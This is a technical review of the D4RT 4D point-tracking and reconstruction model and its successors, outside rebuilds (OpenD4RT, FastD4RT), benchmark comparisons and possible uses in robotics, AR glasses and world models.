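where $\mathbf{p}=(x,y,z)$ is the point's position at the source time, in the coordinates of that frame's camera, and $S$ is an image patch showing what the point looks like. The patch can come from any frame in which the point is visible, even one in another segment. A position behind a column is a valid starting point, whereas a pixel there would show the column.

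To follow the shirt through a long video, Point4D does the following:

1. Convert the starting pixel to a 3D position with a predicted depth map, and save the patch around it.
2. Query the position for every frame of the first segment.
3. Take the predicted position in the first frame that the next segment shares, and convert it to that segment's coordinates with the Sim(3) transformation.
4. Query the converted position in the next segment, with the same saved patch.

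In the runner example, step 3 passes on the shirt's estimated position in frame 41, when the shirt is behind the column. The second segment also includes the frames from 51 onward, where the shirt is visible again, so that segment's scene representation has information about where the shirt went.

This design is less unified than D4RT's. Point4D needs a depth map before it can form the first query, so it has separate output modules for depth and camera poses. It starts from the weights of Depth Anything 3, a network already trained to predict both.

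Point4D's developers trained three versions of the network to test their changes. The error in the table is the average distance from the true position, in metres. Survival is the average fraction of the video that passes before a track first strays from the true position by more than a set limit, averaged over limits from 10 centimetres to 1 metre. The videos are 200-frame sequences from the synthetic datasets PointOdyssey and Dynamic Replica.

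| Query | PointOdyssey, error | PointOdyssey, survival | Dynamic Replica, error | Dynamic Replica, survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, as in D4RT | 0.891 | 0.283 | 0.712 | 0.422 |
| 3D position, patch from the source frame | 0.869 | 0.380 | 0.825 | 0.266 |
| 3D position, patch from any frame | 0.616 | 0.514 | 0.155 | 0.812 |

The 3D position alone helped little on PointOdyssey and made the results worse on Dynamic Replica. Because the patch always came from the source frame, the network was not trained on hidden points, and at a join the patch could show the column. Most of the improvement came from combining the 3D position with a patch from another frame. On short videos without joins, the pixel version was nearly as good as the full one. Its errors on two tests were 0.279 and 0.110, compared with 0.274 and 0.091 for the full version.

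This comparison is the closest available test of D4RT's query on long videos, but it uses Point4D's network and training data. The paper has no results for D4RT itself. It compares Point4D with several other systems, and the table gives their errors in metres.

| System | PointOdyssey, 200 frames | PointOdyssey, 500 frames | Dynamic Replica, 200 frames | Dynamic Replica, 300 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
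| V-DPM | 0.736 | 1.458 | 0.386 | 0.478 |
| 4RC | 0.789 | 1.597 | 0.336 | 0.418 |
| TAPIP3D | 0.952 | 1.020 | 0.185 | 0.198 |
| SpatialTrackerV2 | 0.498 | 1.008 | 0.218 | 0.251 |
| Point4D | 0.616 | 0.972 | 0.155 | 0.174 |

SpatialTrackerV2 is more accurate than Point4D on the 200-frame PointOdyssey videos, but at 500 frames its error doubles and Point4D is slightly more accurate. Point4D's training included other videos from both datasets, which made up about 40% of its training samples. On Panoptic Studio, the only real footage in the long-video test, Point4D loses its lead in accuracy, with an error of 0.236 compared with 0.234 for SpatialTrackerV2 and 0.230 for TAPIP3D, though its tracks survive longest.

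The researchers also sorted the errors by whether the point was visible at the join. They used 4RC to represent models that start from pixels, and gave it the best of four methods for choosing the next pixel. That method checks every shared frame and picks the one where the point's expected depth best matches the predicted depth map. A mismatch suggests that something else is in front of the point.

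| Point at the join | PointOdyssey, 4RC | PointOdyssey, Point4D | Dynamic Replica, 4RC | Dynamic Replica, Point4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.672 | 0.548 | 0.290 | 0.140 |
| Hidden behind something | 0.915 | 0.597 | 0.574 | 0.202 |
| Outside the picture | 1.097 | 1.147 | 0.335 | 0.309 |

Point4D's biggest advantage is on hidden points, as expected from its design. It has little or no advantage on points outside the picture. One of the simpler methods for 4RC, which assumes that such points stand still, did better than Point4D on both datasets, with errors of 0.758 and 0.260. That assumption is usually right because most points that leave the picture belong to the still background.

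Point4D passes only a position and a patch from one segment to the next. If a point is out of sight for a whole segment, that segment's scene representation contains no evidence about it, so the predicted position becomes unreliable. Errors in depth and in joining the segments also carry over into each new query.

### UniQuery4R and Gen4P: removing the table of times

UniQuery4R, released in August 2026, encodes the whole clip, then uses the features at the chosen pixel in the source frame as the query. To specify the target time, it lets the query attend only to the target frame's tokens, instead of using a time vector. The model therefore needs no table of time vectors and has no built-in limit on video length.

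The change also reduces the computation needed for each query. For a 504 × 504 frame, the model compares a query with 1,296 tokens, while D4RT compares a query with about 6,100. The target frame's tokens still contain information from other frames, because the encoder has already mixed information across frames.

In exchange, UniQuery4R does not offer a choice of reference camera. It gives all 3D positions in the coordinates of the first frame, and a separate module predicts the camera poses. Like D4RT, UniQuery4R still starts from a visible pixel, so it would also lose the runner's shirt at a join.

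UniQuery4R predicts motion as a direction and a distance instead of three coordinates. Training can then penalise a wrong direction for moving points and any nonzero distance for still ones. In a test with shorter training, this reduced the average error in predicted motion from 7.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

UniQuery4R was trained on clips of only 4 to 12 frames but handled 64 frames in one pass on WorldTrack, a set of tracking tests drawn from four datasets. It placed 83.9% of moving points within the distance limits on average, compared with 80.1% for V-DPM, 79.4% for 4RC and 72.8% for OpenD4RT. *UniQuery4R* states that the OpenD4RT score should not be treated as a result for the original D4RT, which the researchers did not test. Part of UniQuery4R's lead over the other models comes from an encoder that its developers pretrained on internal data. When it started from Depth Anything 3's public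 weights instead, it scored 81.3%, still slightly ahead of V-DPM.

A query can drift between body parts that look alike, such as from a runner's right foot to the left, especially over long gaps in time. Each added frame also lengthens encoding by about 46 milliseconds on an A800 processor. The developers say that longer videos still need to be cut into windows, and they leave the problem of joining those windows unsolved.

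Gen4P, released in October, keeps the time vectors but calculates them from a frame's relative position in the clip. For frame $t$ of a clip with $T$ frames, counting from zero, Xia and colleagues use

$$\mathbf{e}(t)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{e}_0+\alpha\,\mathbf{e}_1,\qquad \alpha=\frac{t}{T-1},$$

where the model learns one vector for the start of the clip, $\mathbf{e}_0$, and one for the end, $\mathbf{e}_1$. Source time, target time and reference camera each have their own pair. The middle of a clip gets the same vector whether the clip has 21 frames or 105.

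Xia and colleagues trained the model on clips of 21 to 49 frames and found no significant loss of tracking accuracy at up to 105 frames. They also trained a smaller version with a conventional table for comparison. The calculated vectors raised the share of accurately placed points on Aria Digital Twin from 74.2% to 77.5% and left it almost unchanged on Dynamic Replica (83.2%, against 83.5% with the table), so the main benefit is flexibility. The researchers compared Gen4P with OpenD4RT, not with the original D4RT. They still processed longer videos in overlapping pieces when they tested depth and camera poses.

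### 4RC: a whole frame at a time

4RC, from February 2026, answers queries about whole frames. The user picks a source frame and a target time, and the model predicts where everything visible in that frame is at that time. It divides the answer into two parts:

$$\mathbf{X}_i(\tau)=\mathbf{X}_i(t_i)+\mathbf{D}_i(\tau).$$

The first term gives the 3D position of every pixel in frame $i$ at time $t_i$, when the camera recorded that frame. The second gives how far each point has moved by time $\tau$, and only this term changes for a new target time. All positions use the first camera's coordinates, so a wall has zero motion.

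4RC specifies the target time by adding a time token to each frame before encoding. The motion decoder uses the target frame's time token and attends to that frame's image tokens. The number of frames can therefore vary, and training used clips of 2 to 18 frames.

*4RC* tests whether predicting motion separately helps. Each score in the table is the percentage of points placed within the distance limits. The clips are 24 frames long, with the source frame near the middle.

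| What the network predicts | Kubric | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position plus motion | 85.4 | 56.6 |
| New position, first camera's coordinates | 74.6 | 37.1 |
| New position, each frame's own camera | 70.7 | 19.6 |

D4RT predicts new positions directly, so it might also benefit from this change. But the experiment applies only to 4RC's decoder, and D4RT already learns to predict motion as an extra output.

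On the same two datasets, V-DPM scored 71.1 and 41.4, well below the full version of 4RC. Results on WorldTrack depend more on how the researchers aligned the predictions with the true positions. 4RC beat SpatialTrackerV2 on three of the four datasets when they corrected for rotation, shift and scale, but on two when they corrected only for scale. With the scale-only correction, 4RC's score on Panoptic Studio fell from 87.3 to 69.0. The 4RC paper describes D4RT as concurrent work and includes no scores for it.

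Predicting whole frames suits dense output but wastes computation when a user wants only a few points. Like D4RT, 4RC can only follow points visible in the source frame. Its developers report that it struggles with transparent objects, very distant ones such as clouds, and chaotic motion.

They also built a streaming version that processes each frame using only that frame and earlier ones. It stores the tokens of past frames and processes new frames as they arrive, so unlike D4RT, it doesn't have to wait for a clip to finish. Its accuracy score fell slightly on Aria Digital Twin, from 87.8 to 86.1, but fell more on PointOdyssey, from 85.9 to 73.3, and on Waymo's street scenes, from 56.6 to 46.0.

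## What outside researchers found when they rebuilt D4RT

Google DeepMind has published D4RT's method and results, but Bi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that its code and weights were not public. Outside researchers therefore have to rebuild the model before they can run it. The best-known rebuild, OpenD4RT, falls far short of the published accuracy. A later rebuild comes much closer on tracking, and outside measurements support the claim that the design is fast.

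### The rebuilds

OpenD4RT reproduces D4RT's whole architecture and training recipe. According to Bi and colleagues, its developers report the strongest results among recent 4D tracking methods. Several papers, including those on UniQuery4R and Gen4P, use it in place of D4RT. In *AdaPixFlow*, Viswanath and Bera (2026) compared it with their own method for predicting how objects move between and after the recorded moments.

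Other projects cover only part of the model. A package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, contains code for a D4RT-style network that users can train themselves. The example in its instructions has six encoder layers and clips of up to 10 frames, compared with 40 layers and 48 frames in the original. The release is about 20 kilobytes, so it can't include trained weights, since a billion parameters at two bytes each would take up about 2 gigabytes.

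A partial open-source rebuild from 2026 uses VGGT's pretrained encoder and public datasets. That encoder had already learned a lot of 3D geometry, so the project tests D4RT's queries and decoder more than its training recipe.

### OpenD4RT's scores beside the original's

Bi and colleagues tested the OpenD4RT weights on the benchmarks from the D4RT paper. They ran the weights with the community's code and with their own faster program, and got almost the same accuracy from both. The table compares the scores from their program with those Zhang and colleagues published. Higher is better for pose AUC and for AJ, which combines position and visibility, while lower is better for the errors.

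| Test | OpenD4RT weights | Original D4RT |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AJ, DriveTrack | 0.012 | 0.257 |
| Tracking AJ, ADT | 0.023 | 0.240 |
| Tracking AJ, Panoptic Studio | 0.065 | 0.138 |
| Depth error, Sintel | 0.392 | 0.171 |
| Depth error, ScanNet | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Depth error, KITTI | 0.097 | 0.055 |
| Depth error, Bonn | 0.071 | 0.036 |
| Camera position error (ATE), Sintel | 0.145 | 0.065 |
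| Camera rotation error, ScanNet (degrees) | 2.159 | 0.302 |
| Pose AUC, Re10K | 67.9 | 83.5 |

OpenD4RT's depth errors are about 2 to 3.5 times as large as D4RT's, but the model still works. Its depth error is about the same as MapAnything's on Sintel and close to VGGT's on KITTI. Its tracking is much worse, with scores one twentieth of D4RT's on DriveTrack and one tenth on ADT.

The table leaves out two tests because the groups seem to have scored them differently. For point clouds, Bi and colleagues rescaled both the predicted and the true points, while Zhang and colleagues describe only shifting them to a common centre.

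The other omitted test is tracking in one fixed coordinate system. On ADT, the OpenD4RT weights placed 34.8% of points within the distance limits, compared with 31.9% for the original. But the average distance from the true position was 1.78 for the OpenD4RT weights and 0.096 for the original. In the moving camera's coordinates, the OpenD4RT weights placed only 4.7% of points within the limits, while the original again scored 31.9%. The two groups therefore almost certainly used different limits for the fixed coordinate system.

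### Longer videos and wrong focal lengths

Zhang and colleagues' tracking scores are for 48-frame clips. Bi and colleagues tracked points through the full videos, which last 300 frames in ADT. To measure the effect of video length, they cut the ADT videos to four lengths. The last column gives the AJ for FastD4RT, their faster way of running the same weights.

| Frames | OpenD4RT weights | Same weights with FastD4RT |
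|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.109 | 0.156 |
| 128 | 0.058 | 0.087 |
| 192 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| 300 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

The rebuild's AJ drops almost fivefold when videos lengthen from 64 to 300 frames, because longer videos need more joins between segments. At 64 frames, it scores a little under half of the original's 0.240, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one in the full test.

Even a 64-frame video is longer than a clip, so it needs one join. FastD4RT avoids that join by encoding only every second frame, which lets the whole video fit into one clip. Its AJ of 0.156 is about two thirds of the original's. The rebuild correctly predicts whether a point is visible 92.4% of the time at 64 frames, compared with 92.6% for the original on its 48-frame clips.

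The original D4RT also has to join segments, so its tracking scores would presumably fall on longer videos too, but Zhang and colleagues have not published any tracking scores for such videos.

Much of the rebuilt model's problem on DriveTrack is its estimate of the focal length. When Bi and colleagues supplied the true intrinsics, its AJ rose fivefold, from 0.012 to 0.060. The original's AJ rose by only 18%, to 0.304, which suggests that it already estimated the focal length fairly well. With the true intrinsics, the original still scores five times as high. Some of that gap is probably due to video length, since DriveTrack's videos have up to 300 frames, but there are no scores for shortened DriveTrack videos to confirm this.

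### Weaker weights

Each test video in Re10K has only ten frames, so there are no segments to join, yet the OpenD4RT weights score 67.9 to the original's 83.5. Video length can't explain that difference. Bi and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to the OpenD4RT weights being weaker than the official ones, and that must be at least part of the explanation.

It doesn't explain why the weights are weaker. The lack of Google DeepMind's unreleased internal training data seems to be a partial explanation at best. When the company trained D4RT without that data, the model's shift-corrected depth error on Sintel rose from 0.150 to 0.198, about a third of the way to OpenD4RT's 0.307, and its estimates of camera position did not get any worse.

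Network size is not a good explanation either. The smaller D4RT from the colour-patch test had lower errors than OpenD4RT in both depth (0.302 on Sintel) and camera position (0.091).

The remaining possibilities are a shorter or less careful training run, a different mix of public data, and details that the paper doesn't specify. The architecture may also differ. Bi and colleagues write that cutting the scene representation to 512 tokens reduces the computation for attention by a factor of about 24, which implies about 12,300 tokens before the cut. Blocks of two frames, as in the original, would give 6,144, so OpenD4RT may use blocks of one frame. If so, it could not reuse the first layer of VideoMAE unchanged, which may matter because pretraining made a very large difference to the original.

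These results are weak evidence against Google DeepMind's published scores. A faulty rebuild can do badly however good the original is, and the longest videos in the tracking test were over six times as long as the original's clips. Someone who downloads OpenD4RT should expect the accuracy in the middle column of the first table.

### A rebuild with better tracking

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained their own reproduction of D4RT for *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning*. The team, from the University of Virginia, Meta and other institutions, used eight public datasets and 200,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original. To test a new collection of training data, they trained the model once with it and once without. The table gives the AJ for both versions. DexYCB shows hands grasping objects, and DROID shows robot arms at work.

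| Test | Public datasets only | With the new data |
|---|---|---|
| ADT | 0.183 | 0.212 |
| Panoptic Studio | 0.456 | 0.493 |
| DexYCB | 0.638 | 0.632 |
| DROID | 0.313 | 0.336 |
| Average | 0.397 | 0.418 |

Without the new data, this rebuild scores 0.183 on ADT, eight times the score Bi and colleagues measured for OpenD4RT on full-length videos. The original D4RT scored 0.240, or 0.307 with known camera intrinsics. On Panoptic Studio, the rebuild scores 0.456, higher than the original's 0.138 without known intrinsics and 0.372 with them.

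Chen and colleagues report a higher score than Google DeepMind on Panoptic Studio, but this may not mean their model is better, because the scores come from separate papers and AJ is very sensitive to clip length, known intrinsics and the rule for rescaling. Still, a network with D4RT's architecture can clearly track points about as well as the published scores suggest, even when trained only on public data and for fewer steps. That makes it more likely that OpenD4RT's low tracking scores come from its particular weights and the length of the test videos rather than from a flaw in the published design. Chen and colleagues did not test depth or camera poses, so their work doesn't check D4RT's claims about either.

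Their new dataset, EgoTAP-4D, contains real footage with 3D tracks on bodies that bend, which D4RT's named training data lacks. It has 5,399 first-person videos averaging 198 seconds each, or 297 hours in total. The tracks for still surfaces come from measured depth and camera poses. A conventional tracker follows moving surfaces while they stay in view, and motion capture provides hand positions where available.

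Conventional trackers often lose a point that leaves the picture and comes back. Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to find these points again on objects that returned after at least three seconds. The model could zoom in, compare parts of the two images side by side and revise its answer. On a hand-labelled sample of such points, it scored 76.9% for position, close to the 79.3% agreement between two human annotators. The best conventional tracker scored 40.1%. The researchers then applied further checks and kept about a third of the points tested.

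Adding this collection raised the AJ on three of the four tests. The increase on Panoptic Studio is the most interesting because that test uses fixed cameras that film people from outside, and the footage looks very different from first-person video. This increase suggests that D4RT's design could still benefit from more real footage of moving bodies. The paper reports only one training run for each version, so the drop of 0.006 on DexYCB may be noise.

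### Speed on another group's computer

OpenD4RT is a fair way to check D4RT's speed, because a network's running time depends on its architecture, its software and the chip, and hardly at all on how good its weights are. Bi and colleagues repeated the D4RT paper's throughput test on an H20 processor, counting how many points each program could track at four frame rates.

| Frames per second | Community code | Bi and colleagues' program | FastD4RT |
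|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1,342 | 6,653 |
| 24 | 475 | 4,173 | 19,109 |
| 10 | 1,719 | 10,360 | 48,641 |
| 1 | 20,926 | 107,761 | 519,872 |

The outside researchers' program, before any of FastD4RT's shortcuts, tracked 2.4 to 2.7 times as many points as Zhang and colleagues reported on an A100. The researchers used a different chip, so the ratio doesn't mean that their software is better, but the result does confirm that a network of this design can produce tracks at the published rate.

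OpenD4RT, the community code, was far slower with the same weights and chip. At 24 frames per second it tracked about a ninth as many points, and at 60 it could not track any. The software causes this gap, but someone who tries OpenD4RT as downloaded could easily conclude that Google DeepMind exaggerated D4RT's speed.

### How FastD4RT skips most of the work

FastD4RT speeds up D4RT without retraining it. Bi and colleagues mainly reduced decoding time, which accounts for most of the time D4RT takes to make depth maps, by using fewer queries and reducing the computation each one needs.

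To reduce the number of queries, FastD4RT decodes only some of the outputs and interpolates the rest. For tracks and camera poses, it queries every third frame and fills in the two frames between. For depth maps and point clouds, it queries a 128 × 128 grid of positions in each frame and enlarges the result to full size, which takes 16,384 queries per frame regardless of the finished map's size.

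For tracks and camera poses in long videos, FastD4RT also encodes only every second frame. If segments start 40 encoded frames apart, this reduces a 300-frame video from 8 segments to 4. FastD4RT was more accurate than the slower program at all four lengths in the ADT test because it had fewer segments to join.

To reduce the computation each query needs, Bi and colleagues studied which parts of the scene representation the decoder uses. For each of the decoder's eight layers, they picked a small set of tokens that received the most attention from a sample of queries. They then measured how much of other queries' attention went to the same tokens. In the first three layers, these tokens received only part of that attention. From the fourth layer on, they received nearly all of it, whether the queries were for tracks, depth or camera poses.

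Bi and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve information specific to each query, while the later ones use a shared summary of the whole scene. For example, queries about the swan's beak and the far bank would use different tokens in layer 2 but nearly the same ones in layer 6.

FastD4RT therefore runs 768 sample queries on each segment and keeps the 512 most useful tokens for each attention calculation in the last five layers. All later queries use only those tokens in these layers. With about 12,300 tokens in the scene representation, a query normally requires about 98,000 comparisons across the eight layers. The shortcut reduces this to about 39,000, nearly all in the first three layers.

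The researchers also tried letting every query choose its own 512 tokens. Accuracy was about the same, but the program first had to compute the full attention scores for each query. That version was only 1.2 to 3.4 times faster than normal decoding, compared with 2.1 to 6.2 times for the shared set.

The next table shows how much each shortcut contributes.

| Task | Interpolation only | Shared tokens only | Both |
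|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, Sintel | 4.5 times | 1.9 times | 6.1 times |
| Point cloud, ScanNet | 4.6 times | 1.7 times | 6.2 times |
| Tracking, ADT | 5.1 times | 1.4 times | 5.3 times |
| Tracking, Panoptic Studio | 4.4 times | 1.2 times | 4.2 times |
| Camera poses, Re10K | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

Bi and colleagues write that the two speed-ups multiply, but the measured combined speed-up is smaller. For depth on Sintel, multiplying 4.5 by 1.9 gives 8.6, while the measured figure is 6.1. Choosing the shared tokens also takes time, which may outweigh the time saved when there are few queries. On Panoptic Studio, adding shared tokens to interpolation made tracking slightly slower and lowered AJ from 0.075 to 0.066.

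### How far interpolation can be off

Bi and colleagues prove a limit on the error that interpolation adds. Suppose FastD4RT queries a track every $r$ frames, and the point's acceleration never exceeds $\alpha$. Then the interpolated position differs from D4RT's own answer by at most

$$E\le\frac{r^2}{8}\,\alpha .$$

The worst case is constant acceleration $\alpha$. Between two queried frames $a$ and $b$, the true path then differs from the straight line by $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(t-a)(b-t)$. This difference is largest halfway, where both brackets equal $r/2$, giving $r^2\alpha/8$. A point that moves at a steady speed in a straight line has no error.

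A car braking at 6 metres per second squared, filmed at 24 frames per second, has an acceleration of 6/24² metres, or about 1 centimetre, per frame squared. With $r=3$, interpolation misplaces a point on the car by at most 1.2 centimetres. The error grows with the square of the spacing, so querying every sixth frame would raise the limit to 4.7 centimetres. For a hand waving with an acceleration of 60 metres per second squared, the estimated position could be off by 12 centimetres even with $r=3$.

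For depth maps, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the difference in depth between neighbouring grid points and $\Delta$ is that difference as a fraction of the depth. If two neighbouring points on a floor are 4 and 4.2 metres away, $\ell$ is 0.2 metres and $\Delta$ is 0.05, so the error is at most 5 millimetres.

This limit holds only on flat surfaces. If one grid point lands on the swan's neck 6 metres away and the next on a bank 20 metres away, a pixel halfway between them gets a depth of 13 metres, where there is only air. Such pixels barely affect an average over the whole picture, and FastD4RT's depth error on Sintel is 0.394, against 0.392 without the shortcuts. But Bi and colleagues don't report how sharp the edges are. A coarse grid probably loses some of the sharpness that the colour patches add.

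A separate limit covers the error from using only the shared tokens. If a query would have given a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attention to other tokens, leaving them out changes the attention output by at most $2\varepsilon V$, where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. For $\varepsilon=0.02$, that is 4% of $V$. This limit applies to one step inside the network, so it doesn't directly give an error in centimetres.

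Both limits compare FastD4RT with normal decoding, not with the ground truth, so a change within them can be an improvement, as it was for camera rotation on Sintel. On ScanNet, the rotation error rose by 62%, from 2.16 to 3.50 degrees, which Bi and colleagues call a slight increase. An error of that size would shift a wall 3 metres away by about 18 centimetres instead of 11. Interpolation caused the increase, because the error was 2.15 degrees when they used only the shared tokens.

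FastD4RT might look less attractive with the official weights. The original D4RT's rotation error on ScanNet is 0.30 degrees, so an extra degree from interpolation would more than quadruple it. On Sintel, the original's rotation error is 0.126 degrees, compared with 0.724 for OpenD4RT, so interpolation would have much less shaking to smooth out.

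## Uses in robots, augmented reality and world models

Le Moing and Sajjadi name three possible future uses for D4RT: robots, augmented-reality (AR) glasses and "world models". Neither their article nor the paper by Zhang and colleagues reports an experiment with a robot or a headset. Google DeepMind hasn't made D4RT's weights public. Other groups ran the robot experiments described below, using D4RT's form of query or building on a related network.

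### Robots

Le Moing and Sajjadi write that D4RT can give robots the awareness they need for "safe navigation and dextrous manipulation". To navigate safely, a delivery robot on a pavement has to know roughly where people are and which way they are heading. D4RT's tracks contain both, although the positions could be a third of a second old, based on estimates from its speed tests.

A robot arm needs much more precision, and it needs true sizes, which D4RT doesn't provide. If a mug is 60 centimetres away and the scale is 5% too large, the gripper closes 3 centimetres too far back. The robot could correct the scale using its joint angles, which show how far a camera on its wrist has moved. If the arm moves the camera 10 centimetres and D4RT's camera path is 0.2 units long, one unit is 50 centimetres. Other errors would remain. D4RT's depth error on ScanNet's indoor rooms is 2% even after alignment,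 which is 1.2 centimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres. That might be accurate enough for picking up a bowl but probably not for putting a pen in a holder.

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SparQ4D*, avoided running a reconstruction model on the robot at all. They used D4RT-style queries as an extra exercise while training a policy, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their query is

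$$(u,\,v,\,c,\,\Delta t,\,f),$$

and the answer is where the point now visible at pixel $(u,v)$ of camera $c$ is, or will be, after $\Delta t$ steps. The last entry, $f$, sets the coordinates, which can belong to any of the robot's cameras or to one of its grippers. A query about a mug's handle can therefore return its position relative to the left gripper.

At each training step, a small decoder answers 96 queries per camera moment, divided equally among depth, future motion, positions relative to another camera and positions relative to a gripper. Its errors adjust both the decoder and the policy, so the policy learns to represent this geometry. The researchers remove the decoder after training, so the finished robot runs as fast as before. They used no D4RT weights. D4RT locates points at moments the camera has recorded, whereas this policy has to predict future motion from the current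 images alone.

Xie and colleagues added the queries to two existing policies, π0 and π0.5. They also compared these policies with X-WAM and Fast-WAM, two robot models built on a video generator. The table shows success rates on seven simulated tasks, in tidy and randomised scenes, and on five real tasks.

| Policy | Simulation, tidy | Simulation, randomised | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 34.4 |
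| π0 with queries | 85.4 | 85.3 | 44.8 |
| π0.5 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
| π0.5 with queries | 92.6 | 90.1 | 71.2 |
| X-WAM | 85.9 | 86.1 | 22.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 88.6 | 89.4 | 30.4 |

Each policy made 125 attempts on the real robot. The queries raised π0.5's successes from 76 to 89, which could be partly luck. But π0 also gained 13, from 43 to 56, which makes luck a less likely explanation. π0.5's largest real-world gain was in hanging mugs on a rack (32% to 52%), where alignment matters a lot, and it showed no gain in stacking bowls.

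The benefit was small on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the lighting, camera position and other conditions. π0.5's average rose from 84.4% to 85.0%, but its success rate with moved cameras fell from 78.4% to 73.8%.

One side experiment by Xie and colleagues bears on D4RT's design. When they trained π0.5 with a head that predicts dense output for the whole image, it succeeded in 85.9% of attempts in the tidy simulation. With 96 scattered depth queries instead, it succeeded in 88.6%. Doubling the full method's queries from 96 to 192 brought no further gain. For this purpose at least, training on a few scattered points was no worse than dense prediction.

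To label the training data, the researchers ran the 2D tracker CoTracker3 on recorded video and, for the real robot, estimated depth with another network. D4RT could in principle do both jobs. Labelling recorded video looks like a more realistic use for D4RT in robotics than steering a robot live, because delay doesn't matter. Other groups would need D4RT's weights to try this.

In *TCP4D*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to recover a robot's actions from ordinary video in order to label it, which requires more than a point tracker such as D4RT provides. The natural point to track is the tool centre point, where the gripper acts, but this often lies in the empty space between the gripper's fingers. A D4RT query for that pixel would follow the table behind it. Even a perfect path for the right point would leave out which way the gripper is turned.

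Several tracked points on the gripper would be enough to compute its orientation, using the same kind of fit that D4RT uses for cameras. Peng and colleagues argue that such steps need knowledge of the specific robot and accumulate errors. They instead trained a network, starting from 4RC's weights, to output the tool's position and orientation directly. Its average position error was 7.6 millimetres on DROID, a large collection of robot videos, though only after Sim(3) alignment. After ten demonstrations with a different arm, its error on that arm was 8.9 millimetres. An extended version that also predicts the tool's next 32 poses controlled a real robot and succeeded in 78% of attempts at two tasks.

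Chen and colleagues' reproduction of D4RT is closer to the original, and they also tested it on DROID. They picked points on the robot arm and calculated their true positions from the arm's joint angles. This measures how well the network tracks the rigid arm, the one thing in the scene whose position the robot already has, but not how well it tracks the objects the robot handles. The test doesn't involve controlling a robot.

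### AR glasses

AR glasses draw virtual objects over the wearer's view of a room. To keep a label on a lamp, they need to know where the lamp is and how the wearer's head is moving. The shortest delay that seemed practical for D4RT on an A100 was 0.17 seconds. In that time, a head turning at 60 degrees per second moves about 10 degrees, so a label 2 metres away would slide about 35 centimetres off the lamp. Headsets usually track the head with motion sensors as well as cameras, so D4RT might only have to supply the shape of the room, which changes more slowly.

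To hide a virtual ball behind a real sofa, augmented reality software has to compare their distances from the camera at every pixel where they might overlap. This requires a depth map, and D4RT is slowest when producing dense output. One 256 × 256 map takes an estimated 1.6 seconds on an A100 GPU. Querying only the pixels around the ball would be much faster.

All this would also have to run on a small chip. At two bytes per parameter, the encoder and decoder together take up about 2.3 gigabytes. Encoding one clip takes roughly 8 trillion multiplications, so refreshing the scene six times a second would take about 50 trillion a second. An A100 GPU can do that but draws up to 400 watts, which would drain the battery in a pair of glasses almost immediately and produce enough heat to burn the wearer.

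Le Moing and Sajjadi are more cautious about augmented reality than about robots, writing that D4RT's efficiency "contributes to making on-device deployment a tangible reality". They give its speed on a TPU, a data-centre chip, but not on a phone or headset. A smaller encoder is the obvious way to make D4RT run on such devices, though its depth estimates would be less accurate. The device could also send video to a server, which would add some network delay.

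The closest test to AR use is the Aria Digital Twin benchmark. D4RT practically tied with SpatialTrackerV2 there when given the camera's true intrinsics, which a maker of AR glasses would know. But the benchmark uses recorded clips, so it is weak evidence about live use.

### What a set of points leaves out

Many uses require more than accurate positions. Suppose D4RT has located every visible point on a kitchen table with a mug on it.

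The points have gaps between them, and the output doesn't show whether a gap is solid. To roll a virtual marble across the table, an app would need a continuous surface, usually a mesh of small triangles. Software can build a mesh from the points, and D4RT's surface normals would help, but there are no points on the far side of the mug because the camera never saw it. A robot planning to put its fingers there has to guess the shape.

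The output also doesn't group the points into objects. Points on the mug and points on the table have the same format, and none has a label such as "handle". Once something moves, its tracks can partly help, because points that move together probably belong to the same object.

D4RT's output also lacks weight, friction, stiffness and hinges. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a task that depends on them, in which a four-legged robot with an arm had to put cans into a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model built a copy of the bin, with moving parts, in the physics simulator MuJoCo so that the robot could practise. D4RT could locate the pedal and the lid, but if nobody stepped on the pedal in the video, its output would not show that the pedal moves the lid.

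D4RT cannot predict what happens after a clip ends, because its target time has to be one of the clip's 48 frames. To estimate where a rolling ball will be half a second later, other software has to extend the ball's track, and a straight extension fails once the ball hits something. *RynnWorld-4D* (2026) describes a model that generates future video, with matching depth and motion, from a single colour-and-depth image and a written instruction. Its developers faced a shortage of large datasets that label both shape and motion throughout. D4RT or a similar model could help produce such datasets.

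### What "world model" means

Le Moing and Sajjadi's third and most ambitious claim is that D4RT, by separating camera motion, object motion and still geometry, brings us closer to AI with a true "world model" of physical reality. They call such a model necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Google's own definition of a world model is stricter than this use of the term suggests. In Google's *Project Genie*, it is a system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to what someone does in it. In the notation of reinforcement learning, such a model estimates

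$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\,a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$, given the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including every object's position, speed and properties.

D4RT can estimate where a swan was in any frame of a video, but it has no input for an action. A world model should be able to predict where the swan would go if someone on the bank threw it some bread. Le Moing and Sajjadi begin their article by describing how people see things as they are, as they were a moment ago and as they will be a moment later, and D4RT does the first two of these.

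World Labs, which makes a 3D world generator called Marble, divides world models into renderers that output images, simulators that output states, and planners that output actions in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The taxonomy starts from the usual picture of an agent that acts on the world but only partly observes its state. D4RT falls outside the three kinds because it works backwards from observations to part of the state, namely the positions of points. A simulator needs such a starting state before it can predict anything about a real room, and in that sense D4RT could be a step towards a world model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that a world model can combine scene representation with prediction, but treats the two as separate functions.

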